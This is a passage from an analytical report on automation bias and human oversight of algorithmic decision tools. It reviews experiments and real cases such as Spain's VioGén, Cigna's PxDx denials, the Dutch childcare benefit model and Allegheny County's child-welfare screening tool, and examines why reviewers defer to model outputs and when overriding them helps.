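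The researchers also gave every reader the unaided round first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Some of the 33 changes may have had nothing to do with the model, because a radiologist who reads an ambiguous report twice may reach two different conclusions. Two junior readers are too few to represent all junior radiologists. The ratio of seven to one is encouraging, but hospitals can't assume they would see the same ratio.

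### Conditions that raise or lower acceptance

The experiments used different tasks and measures, so their percentages do not belong on one scale. Comparisons within each experiment are more informative.

| Condition | Wrong outputs had more influence | Wrong outputs had less influence | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Inexperienced radiologists, 19.8% accurate when the suggestion was wrong | Very experienced radiologists, 45.5% accurate | Small groups; no detectable effect of hiring experience in Wilson and colleagues |
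| Subtlety of the error | Moderate racial bias, which participants matched | Severe racial bias, which they followed 85–91% of the time | Small difference; the applicants were equally qualified |
| Direction of the error | Harsh grades with an AI label, compared with a colleague's | Lenient grades, where the AI label made no clear difference | In Goulas and colleagues, lenient grades left larger gaps under both labels |
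| Borderline cases | Ambiguous reports on plaques | Clearer reports | Only two junior readers in Wang and colleagues |
| Feedback | Physicians followed wrong labels despite seeing every outcome | Not tested | No group without feedback in Vinas and colleagues |

The last row seems to conflict with Berger and colleagues' more hopeful analysis, in which people working with AI tended to do better if they learned the correct answer after each case. But the physicians learned only whether a patient recovered, and had to compare groups to work out whether the labels were correct. A caseworker who hears that a claimant won an appeal gets the more useful feedback on individual cases that Berger and colleagues describe, while one who sees only how many claims the office refused this month does not.

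Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), a systematic review of 35 studies, also identifies professional expertise, knowledge of AI and the effort required to check an output as influences on automation bias. The review appeared too early to include the grading, treatment and plaque experiments, and newer work makes two of its themes look less straightforward. Teachers who were confident with technology deferred more to harsh AI grades, and Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians even though they were trained in AI. Ease of checking may also matter, but it does not ensure that reviewers correct errors. The Greek teachers only had to count the correct answers on a list of five, yet on average they left about half of the harsh error uncorrected.

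## How often do reviewers overrule systems in actual use?

Organisations that run real systems usually don't know which outputs their reviewers should have changed, unlike researchers who plant the wrong outputs themselves. The most these organisations can easily report is how many outputs their reviewers changed, and few report even that. Of five well-known cases, from Spain, Poland, Britain, the United States and the Netherlands, only the Spanish one has an override rate that officials have repeated in public.

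Several of these tools are also simpler than the models in the experiments. They add up points or apply fixed rules that people wrote, and only the Dutch one clearly learned from data as it ran. The reviewer still has much the same job in each case, which is to decide whether to accept a result about a person.

### Spain: police officers who can only raise the score

When a woman in most of Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a form in VioGén, a system that the Interior Ministry launched in 2007. According to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that investigates algorithms, the form lists 35 risk indicators, and the officer marks each as present or not present. The program weights the indicators, adds them up and converts the total into a risk level.

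A one-point difference in the total can change how police handle a case. In the version before 2019, a total of 21 meant low risk and 22 meant medium risk. Police reassess medium-risk cases every 30 days and low-risk cases every 60, and the protection measures become stricter at each higher level. At the highest level, police may give the woman an alarm button, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

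Officers see the level and can raise it but not lower it. They left it unchanged in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas and AlgorithmWatch both take this figure from a 2014 study, and the ministry has since replaced the form more than once. Most people who quote the figure seem not to realise how old it is. Officials gave The New York Times the same figure ten years later, for an investigation that The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). It is unclear whether they had counted again.

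If officers followed the rule, the other 5 per cent were all increases. The override rate therefore can't show how often officers thought a score was too high, and it may also miss some cases where they thought a score was too low. The officer who reviews the score is usually the one who filled in the form, and an officer who expects a higher level could mark a doubtful indicator as present. The program would then return the level the officer wanted, and nobody would record an override.

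The quality of the answers is also a problem. Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through the process, but it found them through a survivors' foundation, so they may not be typical. More than 80 per cent described problems with the questionnaire, such as ambiguous questions or having to answer while in shock. An officer who misunderstood a woman's answers will probably also misjudge whether the resulting score is right.

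Reviewers can also be wrong to overrule a system. In September 2020 Spain's National Court ruled against the Interior Ministry over the Civil Guard's poor protection of a woman who had reported her husband. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) writes that the algorithm had rated her risk as low, and that the officers, without making further inquiries, recorded it as "not appreciated", the lowest level. This conflicts with the rule that officers can't lower a score, but they may have acted under earlier rules, since the summary by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues describes the restriction for the 2019 version of the form.

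### What the Spanish outcomes show

About 8 per cent of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those it rated at low risk later reported being harmed again, according to Interior Ministry figures in The Star. At least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after VioGén assessed their risk. The New York Times looked at a judicial review of 98 of these killings and found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) gives the figure as 55 of 247. This uses the total number of killings instead of the 98 reviewed, which makes the system look more accurate than the review found.

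At the end of 2021, 87 per cent of active cases were at the two lowest risk levels. If the score had nothing to do with danger, about 87 per cent of the women killed should have had such a rating too, but only 55 of 98, or 56 per cent, did. This suggests that the score carries some information, though the comparison is rough because the killings happened over many years and the mix of ratings changed. The score is far too weak for an officer to treat a low rating as a sign that a woman is safe.

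The figures also show the most that the officers' overrides could have achieved. In 1,000 cases with the 2021 mix of ratings, about 453 women would be at the lowest level and 418 at the next. At the ministry's rates, roughly 36 of the first group and 59 of the second would report new harm, 95 in total. Officers would have raised the level in about 50 of the 1,000 cases. Even if every increase had gone to one of those 95 women, about 45 would have stayed at their original level. The true number was probably higher, since some of the increases must have gone to women who were not harmed again.

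Juan José López-Ossorio, the psychologist who has overseen VioGén since its early years, defends the officers' behaviour. He told Australia's ABC News that officers who are very experienced with the tool tend to trust its result, and that the tool reduces biases in professionals' judgement. This is a reasonable argument for using a standard form, but it does not fully justify the 95 per cent acceptance rate, because the officers' trust is only justified if the scores they accepted were mostly right.

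The ministry has since replaced the system with VioGén-2, which took effect on 30 June 2025 under an instruction from the ministry's security department, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025). By then the police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments. The new protocol drops the "not appreciated" level, leaving four, according to the Spanish trade union CCOO. Sanz Gallardo adds that officers must now collect information about a woman's circumstances that a closed list of indicators would leave out.

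Criticism has continued since the change. In March 2026 the Madrid regional government asked for a review of the risk protocols because three of the last four women killed there had been rated low risk (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Four deaths are too few to judge the new system by. If the ministry simply merged the two lowest levels, most women would now be rated low, so most victims would probably have that rating even if the score worked moderately well.

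### Poland: staff who disliked the tool

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. As in Spain, the member of staff who received the result had also entered the data, in this case by interviewing the unemployed person and choosing from preset answers. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 possible answers, according to Niklas in *Profiling the unemployed*. Each entry earned between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and rights, and the total determined the profile.

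The profile then determined what help the person could apply for. Niklas reports that 2 per cent of unemployed people were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III. People in profile III had less chance of getting help, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* found that profiling excluded many people from job programmes and gave them no right of appeal. A wrong profile could therefore do lasting damage unless the member of staff corrected it.

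The program was supposed to advise staff, who could change the profile. They reportedly seldom did, although there appears to be no independently audited figure. Yet in the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent concluded that the system should change. The Greek teachers likewise distrusted AI grading but left much of its excessive harshness uncorrected. Staff can think poorly of a system and still record its results, so surveys of their opinions are a poor way to measure how often they overrule it.

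The system ended for a different reason. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the law behind it before the Constitutional Tribunal. According to AlgorithmWatch, the main objection was that parliament should have specified in the law itself which data the tool could use. The Tribunal ruled against the system on such procedural grounds, and the government withdrew it in 2019 without a judgment on whether the profiles were accurate or whether staff had reviewed them properly.

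### Britain: explaining a rejection but not an acceptance

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest what officials should do next about migrants' cases. The Home Office described IPIC to the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as a set of business rules. Each rule includes or excludes certain conditions and recommends an action for an official to consider. The Home Office says IPIC is meant to let staff spend time on casework instead of searching for the next record to look at.

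The campaign group Privacy International thinks more is at stake. Training materials it obtained refer to recommendations about EU citizens' residence applications, immigration bail conditions, and deportations. The two descriptions are compatible. A recommendation to consider deporting someone determines which case an official opens next and what outcome the official has in mind, but it is not a deportation order, just as a flag on a benefit claim is not a refusal.

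Officials have to provide an explanation only when they reject a recommendation. The Home Office could defend this requirement, since written reasons for rejections would help it find rules that don't work. But it could also discourage busy officials from rejecting recommendations. If an explanation takes five minutes and an official handles 40 cases a day (both figures invented), she would spend 50 minutes a day on explanations if she rejected a quarter of the recommendations, and none if she accepted them all.

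This makes a low override rate hard to interpret, since it could mean that the recommendations are good or that officials want to avoid the extra work. The Home Office does not appear to have published IPIC's override rate, the time officials spend on each recommendation, or the share of recommendations that turn out to be wrong.

Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (18 August 2025) asked the ICO to act against IPIC and a second tool, which concerns electronic monitoring. It challenges the large-scale processing of migrants' personal data. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could be banned from using the algorithms unlawfully. The ICO does not appear to have published a decision.

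### United States: 1.2 seconds per claim

The clearest evidence about review time comes from the health insurer Cigna. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Cigna built a system, PxDx, that let its doctors reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Internal documents showed that over two months the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

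At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of nearly 80 doctors over the two months. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. Even if she had done nothing else for 160 working hours, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

Nobody can weigh a patient's medical history in 1.2 seconds, so this was human review in name only. The denials may still have been correct. A rule that rejects a payment because the diagnosis code doesn't match the treatment could be right nearly every time, and a doctor might have little to add. But if Cigna relied on the rule being accurate, the doctor's signature misled patients about how the company had reached its decision.

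ProPublica based its figures on corporate records and interviews with former Cigna officials. The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, reported that two members of Cigna health plans sued in California, arguing that state rules required a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Cigna replied that it uses the technology to verify coding. The chair of a congressional committee also asked the company for documents. There appears to be no final judgment on PxDx, so the claims in court remain allegations.

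Much less is known about how staff at UnitedHealth, another large insurer, used a program called nH Predict. A 2023 lawsuit alleges that the company used it to deny older patients care after a hospital stay. The patients were in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance for people over 65. The plaintiffs say that the tool overrode their doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

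A lawsuit against UnitedHealth may reveal what its reviewers saw and what happened if they disagreed with the tool. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) addressed the plaintiffs' demand for internal documents, which UnitedHealth had opposed. The magistrate judge granted the demand at least partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that the documents include records of whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement.

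The case is still at an early stage. In May 2026 the court moved the deadlines for expert evidence and for deciding whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of a larger group. The case may end without establishing how often nH Predict was wrong or how often staff corrected it, which is what matters most for human review. The surviving claims concern only whether UnitedHealth broke the terms of its insurance plans, according to the case summary in Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), and a court could decide that without anyone measuring either rate.

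### The Netherlands: a flag without a reason

The Dutch tax authorities used a risk classification model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors. When the model flagged someone as a fraud risk, a civil servant had to review the case by hand. But the civil servant received no information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

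DWP employees in Britain don't know that a model referred a request to them. The Dutch civil servant apparently did know that the system had flagged the case as risky, but not what to look for. Such a reviewer can check the whole file, which takes a long time, or assume that the case was flagged for a good reason. Clearing the applicant is the hardest choice to justify, because the reviewer doesn't know the reason for the flag and so can't show that it was a bad one.

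The secrecy also affected parents. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, explains in *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* that parents who tried to find out what mistake they had made got no answer. A parent who could have told the reviewer that an income figure was from last year never learned that the figure was the problem, so the reviewer lost the best source of evidence that the model lacked.

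The model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. Better reviewers might have noticed this, but the same office also searched by hand for all applicants of a certain nationality after suspecting some people of that background of fraud. Reviewers who share the model's assumptions will see little reason to override it. The manual searches also make it hard to say how much of the scandal the model caused. The families' debts, divorces and broken homes followed from the authorities' decisions as a whole, and officials would have made some of them without any software.

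The official response went further than in the other four cases. A parliamentary report found institutional bias and said authorities had hidden information or misled parliament, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned. The Dutch data protection agency fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 and announced another penalty the following April, according to *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*, a press report reposted by Against Child Trafficking. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risks discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

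### The cases side by side

In the table, "unknown" means that there appears to be no public figure or description.

| System | What the reviewer had | Average time | What an override took | Override rate | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén | Risk level and the officer's own interview | Unknown | Raising the level; the 2019 rules barred lowering it | About 5%, from a 2014 study | New version since June 2025 |
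| Polish profiling | Profile and the staff member's own interview | Unknown | Changing the profile | Reportedly low, not audited | Withdrawn in 2019 |
| Home Office IPIC | Recommended next action | Unknown | An explanation, which an acceptance did not need | Unknown | In dispute before the ICO |
| Cigna PxDx | A proposed denial, with no need to open the file | 1.2 seconds | Unknown | Unknown | No known final judgment |
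| UnitedHealth nH Predict | Disputed | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown | Lawsuit continues |
| Dutch risk model | A flagged case, without the reasons | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Fines paid for by a wider scandal; calls to halt such profiling |

The gaps are themselves a finding, because they show that hardly any of these organisations has told the public what its reviewers did, although all of them could point to a person who came between the software's output and the final decision. A log of outputs, final decisions and review times would fill most of the empty cells, and an organisation that runs its reviews on a computer could collect one cheaply.

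The cases are also a biased sample. They are famous because something went wrong or because campaigners and journalists investigated them. A benefit office whose staff carefully corrected a mediocre model would rarely make the news, so we can't infer from these cases how reviewers behave in general.

### When nobody knows the error rate

An override rate means little without the model's error rate, and there is no reliable error rate for any of these systems. The 95 per cent acceptance rate for VioGén is therefore consistent with either excellent or very poor review.

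Appeals seem to offer a way to estimate how often an insurer's denials are wrong, but the estimate can be very uncertain when most denials are never appealed. ProPublica reports figures that the chair of the congressional committee cited for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans. Patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance, and about 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. These were not PxDx denials, and the chair only asked whether Cigna's other plans had similar rates.

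Of 1,000 such refusals, patients would appeal 200 and win 160. If every successful appeal revealed an error, the error rate would be 16 per cent if all 800 unappealed refusals were correct and 96 per cent if they were all wrong. Neither extreme is plausible, since patients with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, but many sick people never do. The appeals alone can't narrow the range much further.

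It is unclear even what should count as an error in VioGén's ratings. A low rating means that violence is unlikely, so some women with a correct low rating will still be attacked. Women with a correct high rating may not be attacked, because the police respond by protecting them. Suppose that 30 of 100 women at high risk would be attacked without protection, and that protection reduces this to 10. Someone looking only at outcomes might conclude from the 90 women who were not attacked that the ratings were too high, although 20 of them were safe because the police acted on the ratings.

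The records are also incomplete because they include only the violence that women report. A Spanish survey that Eticas cites found that only 21.7 per cent of women who had suffered gender violence had reported the aggressor. Women in VioGén have already gone to the police once, so they may be more willing to report again, but some won't, particularly if the first visit went badly. The 8 and 14 per cent who reported new harm are therefore minimum figures.

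Researchers would normally deal with this by comparing women who received protection with similar women who didn't. Eticas notes that this is impossible for legal, ethical and social reasons, since the police can't leave women in danger to test a score. A blind second review of past cases would still be possible. It would show how often the score and an independent judgement differ, but not which was right.

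## Why do reviewers defer to a model?

A log entry that records a reviewer's acceptance of a model's output doesn't record the reason for it. Suppose a model wrongly flags an honest claimant's request as fraudulent, and three caseworkers would each refuse the request and leave the same log entry. Ana refuses without opening the file. Ben finds a payslip in the file that supports the claimant, but refuses anyway because the system is usually right. Carol refuses after reading a version of the file that contains only data the model has already processed, knowing that the model has been more accurate than she has on similar files.

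Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call Ana's behaviour weak automation bias and Ben's strong automation bias. Carol shows no bias on their account, because automation bias requires accessible evidence against the output. Evidence is accessible if someone with the reviewer's expertise could, with effort, recognise that it conflicts with the output. A payslip on page 280 of a file that the reviewer has two minutes to read wouldn't be accessible.

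Even experiments often fail to show why people defer to an automated system. In a flight simulation that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire, and 75 per cent of them did. Only 25 per cent made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. These figures don't show whether the pilots ignored their instruments or read them and trusted the checklist more.

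Two other experiments they cite are easier to classify, the first as Ana's behaviour and the second as Ben's. In the first, 120 medical students used prescribing software in simple scenarios. Incorrect advice increased errors of commission by 65.8 per cent compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have shown it was wrong. In the second, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI help, they dropped their own assessment for the AI's conflicting one. This improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct one with a wrong one 38 times.

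### What Ana and Ben do wrong

Jovchevski and colleagues consider Ana negligent. She doesn't mean to harm the claimant, but her job requires her to look, and by not looking she exposes someone else to a risk she could have avoided.

Ben did look, so they make two different complaints against him. One is that he gives up his autonomy by no longer acting on his own beliefs. Their example is a radiologist who sees a lung nodule with irregular edges in a patient with a significant smoking history. He believes it is probably not benign, but discharges the patient because the system classified it as benign. They admit that this argument covers only reviewers who are sure of their evidence. If Ben doubts himself and trusts the system more, refusing the claim is consistent with his beliefs. They would then look at his behaviour over time. If he keeps abandoning correct judgements for wrong outputs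 and never trusts the system less, he has stopped revising his beliefs in response to evidence. But many reviewers never learn which of their decisions were wrong, so Ben may have no evidence to respond to.

Their other complaint concerns his duty to the claimant. They argue that when a decision could seriously harm someone, an organisation keeps a person in the loop to weigh the reasons that apply to that case. "The system is usually right" is not specific to the case, because it would justify refusing anyone the system flags. They even suggest that an error made by deferring to the system is morally more troubling than the same error by a machine with full authority to decide.

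That last claim is plausible because the office told the claimant that a person had judged her case when nobody really had, even though she loses the same money either way. The argument from duty is therefore more persuasive than the one from autonomy, which is mostly about what Ben loses.

### When deference is rational

A defender of Ben could answer that he serves claimants better by yielding to the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model is right in 90 per cent of cases, Ben is right in 80 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases they will disagree in 260, and the model will be right in 180 of those and Ben in the other 80. The office decides 900 cases correctly if Ben always yields and 800 if he always follows his own judgement. Anyone who examined only the 80 cases in which he gave up a correct judgement would diagnose strong automation bias,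 even though yielding prevents 100 more errors than it causes.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept part of this defence. They think deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on a task that people can't verify in a reasonable time. But they deny that low confidence in one's own judgment makes deference rational in general. They imagine a loan officer who thinks a small-business applicant will probably repay, though he isn't confident. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few people who, like this applicant, have irregular gig-economy incomes, but he defers because the system has generally served him well. He is biased despite his modesty, because he has a specific reason to distrust this output.

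The example is convincing, but the calculation left out that Ben doesn't have to treat every disagreement alike. Suppose that in 60 of the 260 he has a payslip the model never processed, and that he is right in 50 of those but in only 30 of the other 200. If he insists in the 60 and yields in the 200, the office decides 940 cases correctly, more than under either fixed policy. To do this, he must know when he is likely to be right. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) lists well-calibrated confidence as one of two conditions for a human–machine team to outperform both of its members.

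The reply to the defence is weaker where Jovchevski and colleagues infer excessive trust from decisions that turned out badly, since a sensible policy also produces some bad decisions. Deferring made the pathologists' decisions worse 38 times and better 29 times, a difference that chance could easily explain. It is fairer to conclude that deferring didn't help them than that they were biased on each of the 38 occasions.

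A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, described in the same article, is stronger evidence that people behave like Ben. Participants saw a stranger's past choices, judged whether the stranger would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 per cent when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

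### Mechanisms in the reviewer

People who see a number before forming their own estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. The Greek teachers did this whether the suggested grade was attributed to a colleague or to the AI. Anchoring may also have contributed to the radiologists' errors in the mammography experiment, where the suggested grade came with the image. It explains the pathologists' behavior less well, because they had their own assessments to compare with the AI's. The evidence for anchoring is fairly good for scores and grades, but a reviewer making a yes-or-no decision can't choose an answer partway between their own and the model's.

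A reviewer who disagrees with an output also weighs her confidence in herself against her trust in the model, and she will yield if her confidence falls faster than her trust. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) treat the accuracy of people's self-confidence as a main influence on whether they rely on AI suggestions or resist them. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes an experiment in which people judged the direction of moving dots alongside a partner. The researchers varied only whether participants believed the partner was a machine or a human. Those who believed it was a machine were less confident, even when they were right, and people changed their answers more often when they felt unsure.

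People can keep trusting a model even after learning of its errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many mistakes as they had. Explaining why the aid might err still increased their trust in it. Neither experiment tracked confidence and trust together in the same people, so the idea that one falls faster than the other is only a plausible inference. Judging dots is also very different from reading a claimant's file.

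Rare errors are hard to watch for, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. If a model is wrong in 3 per cent of cases, a caseworker who reads 40 files a day will meet about one wrong output a day. If it is wrong in 0.3 per cent, she will meet about one every eight working days, with more than 300 correct outputs in between. She may stay attentive longer than someone watching a display, but she will find errors just as rarely.

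### Mechanisms that grow with use

A reviewer who checks carefully in her first week may not do so after a year. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments, in which people relied on a system more over time when it gave them direct answers than when it supported their deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. An office that measured only speed during the early period would therefore have judged the system a success.

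Spatola's summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show how much the effect matters. He also reports that human expertise influenced people's decisions more than algorithmic expertise did, which is the opposite of the trust game result. Reliance may therefore grow more because the help is convenient than because people have any special respect for machines.

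INSEAD Knowledge reports on a 12-week chess experiment in which all the students received automatic AI tips at key moments, and a randomly chosen group could also ask for help by clicking a button. Students with the button improved by 30 per cent and the others by 64 per cent. Those with the button knew they relied on it too much, yet they used it more and more. Simply telling reviewers about over-reliance may therefore do little to reduce it.

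The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting such growths and then switched it on or off depending on the date. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the tool arrived to 22.4 per cent in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

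The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without the tool. They point to an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI. If they are right, the doctors lost the habit of searching more than the ability to do it.

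The fall may also have had other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier one, so both the patients and the doctors' workload may have differed. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the effect. However, the two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if their early results had been unusually good by chance. The number of cancers found did not fall, with six before and eight after.

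A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not comparable with the Polish ones.

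| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the later Polish period, doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had without it in the earlier period. One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that exposure to AI may also have lowered doctors' unassisted performance in earlier randomised trials, making the tools look better than they are.

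The studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors still used AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. Their own study could have missed a modest loss, because some inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. Sánchez classes the Polish finding as a signal, meaning a result from a single study or a design open to confounding, which seems right. The Polish case is still the worrying one for human review, because a reviewer who works with a model every week never reaches a phase without AI, as the Norwegian doctors did.

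### Mechanisms in the organisation

A manager could train Ana to recognise automation bias, but if her quota allows two minutes per file, she still won't find the payslip. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. They apply this to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to list potential targets. Evidence suggests that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each name. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to check, the killings that resulted from errors were due to wrongful use of the system, not to the analysts' bias.

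When the pathologists were short of time, they did not yield to the AI more often, but following wrong advice harmed their estimates more. This was a single experiment on one task, and the participants had already formed a judgement. Time pressure probably does more harm when it prevents reviewers from forming one, as with Cigna's 1.2-second denials.

Reviewers may also accept an output they don't believe, because overriding it is riskier for them. Suppose Ben thinks a flag is 70 per cent likely to be wrong. If he wrongly overrides it, his manager will blame him alone, but if he accepts a wrong flag, his manager will mostly blame the system. If a mistaken override brings him three times as much blame as a mistaken acceptance, his expected blame is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for overriding and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for accepting. He therefore accepts the flag and refuses a claimant he thinks is probably honest.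 More generally, if a mistaken override brings *k* times as much blame, he will override only when he is more than *k*/(*k* + 1) sure that the output is wrong, or 75 per cent in this case.

Reviewers may follow a system they doubt because overriding it puts them at risk. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think tools that predict reoffending were particularly reliable. They still preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. In the United States, doctors who prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that monitors prescriptions of drugs such as opioids, risk being labelled "overprescribers" and even losing their licences. The Home Office puts milder pressure on officials by requiring an explanation only when they reject a recommendation. This evidence doesn't show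 how many wrong outputs reviewers accept out of caution. But more training wouldn't help these reviewers, who already doubt the system. Their employer would have to change the consequences they face for overriding it.

Rare errors create a problem of incentives as well as attention. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* presents research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee an AI system can become harder and more expensive as the system becomes more reliable. To illustrate, suppose a caseworker needs to earn £2 on average for a proper check to be worth her effort, and she finds 40 per cent of errors when she checks. If the office pays her only for errors she catches, the bonus per error must be at least £50 when the model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, because 2/(0.1 × 0.4) = 50, and at least £500 when it is wrong in 1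 per cent.

Authority can motivate reviewers too. In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, the economist Susan Athey draws on earlier findings that employees gather information more diligently when the decision is theirs. Her theoretical model suggests that an organisation should consider this effect before deciding how thoroughly to train an AI system, or whether to use one. The model doesn't measure how much diligence an office would lose, but it suggests that Ana might open more files if she expected her own judgement to settle the case.

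## When reviewers overrule a model, are the decisions more accurate or fairer?

A reviewer who resists these pressures and overrides the model can still make the decision worse. When a case has only two possible decisions, overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right. Even then, they may help one group of people more than another.

Whether an override improves a decision depends a lot on what the reviewer knows that the model doesn't. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) separate three ingredients of a prediction. The model uses *X*, the recorded facts about a person, such as age and criminal history. A judge sees *X* too, along with *U*, relevant facts that nobody recorded for the model, such as a gang tattoo. The judge's prediction is also affected by ε, noise such as the judge's own tiredness. An override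 based on *U* can correct the model, while one based on ε can do so only by luck. Judges may also weigh *X* differently for different groups, which is bias rather than noise because it pushes decisions in a consistent direction.

### The hotline in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence in favour of reviewers exists because of a software fault. Screeners at the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to estimate the risk that the authorities will place a child outside the home and the risk that someone will call about the child again. It scores each risk from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the highest score in the case. A placement score of 18 or more makes the case a "mandatory screen-in", although the screener can still decline to investigate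 if a supervisor approves.

Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. Screeners investigated 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The 66 per cent includes the mistaken labels, so the rate for correctly labelled cases must be slightly higher.

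Screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score and around 30 per cent of the rest. The social workers who visited the families provide a check on these decisions. They accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

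The screeners had evidence that the score did not reflect. They heard the call itself, which the model never processed, and they could open the county's records, which still had the correct values for the entries that the fault had turned into zeros. Suppose a caller says a toddler is often alone at night, and the tool shows a score of 12 because a query returned zero for the family's earlier contacts with the hotline. A screener who opens the record and finds three earlier calls has good reason to investigate. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether staff who started later would do as well.

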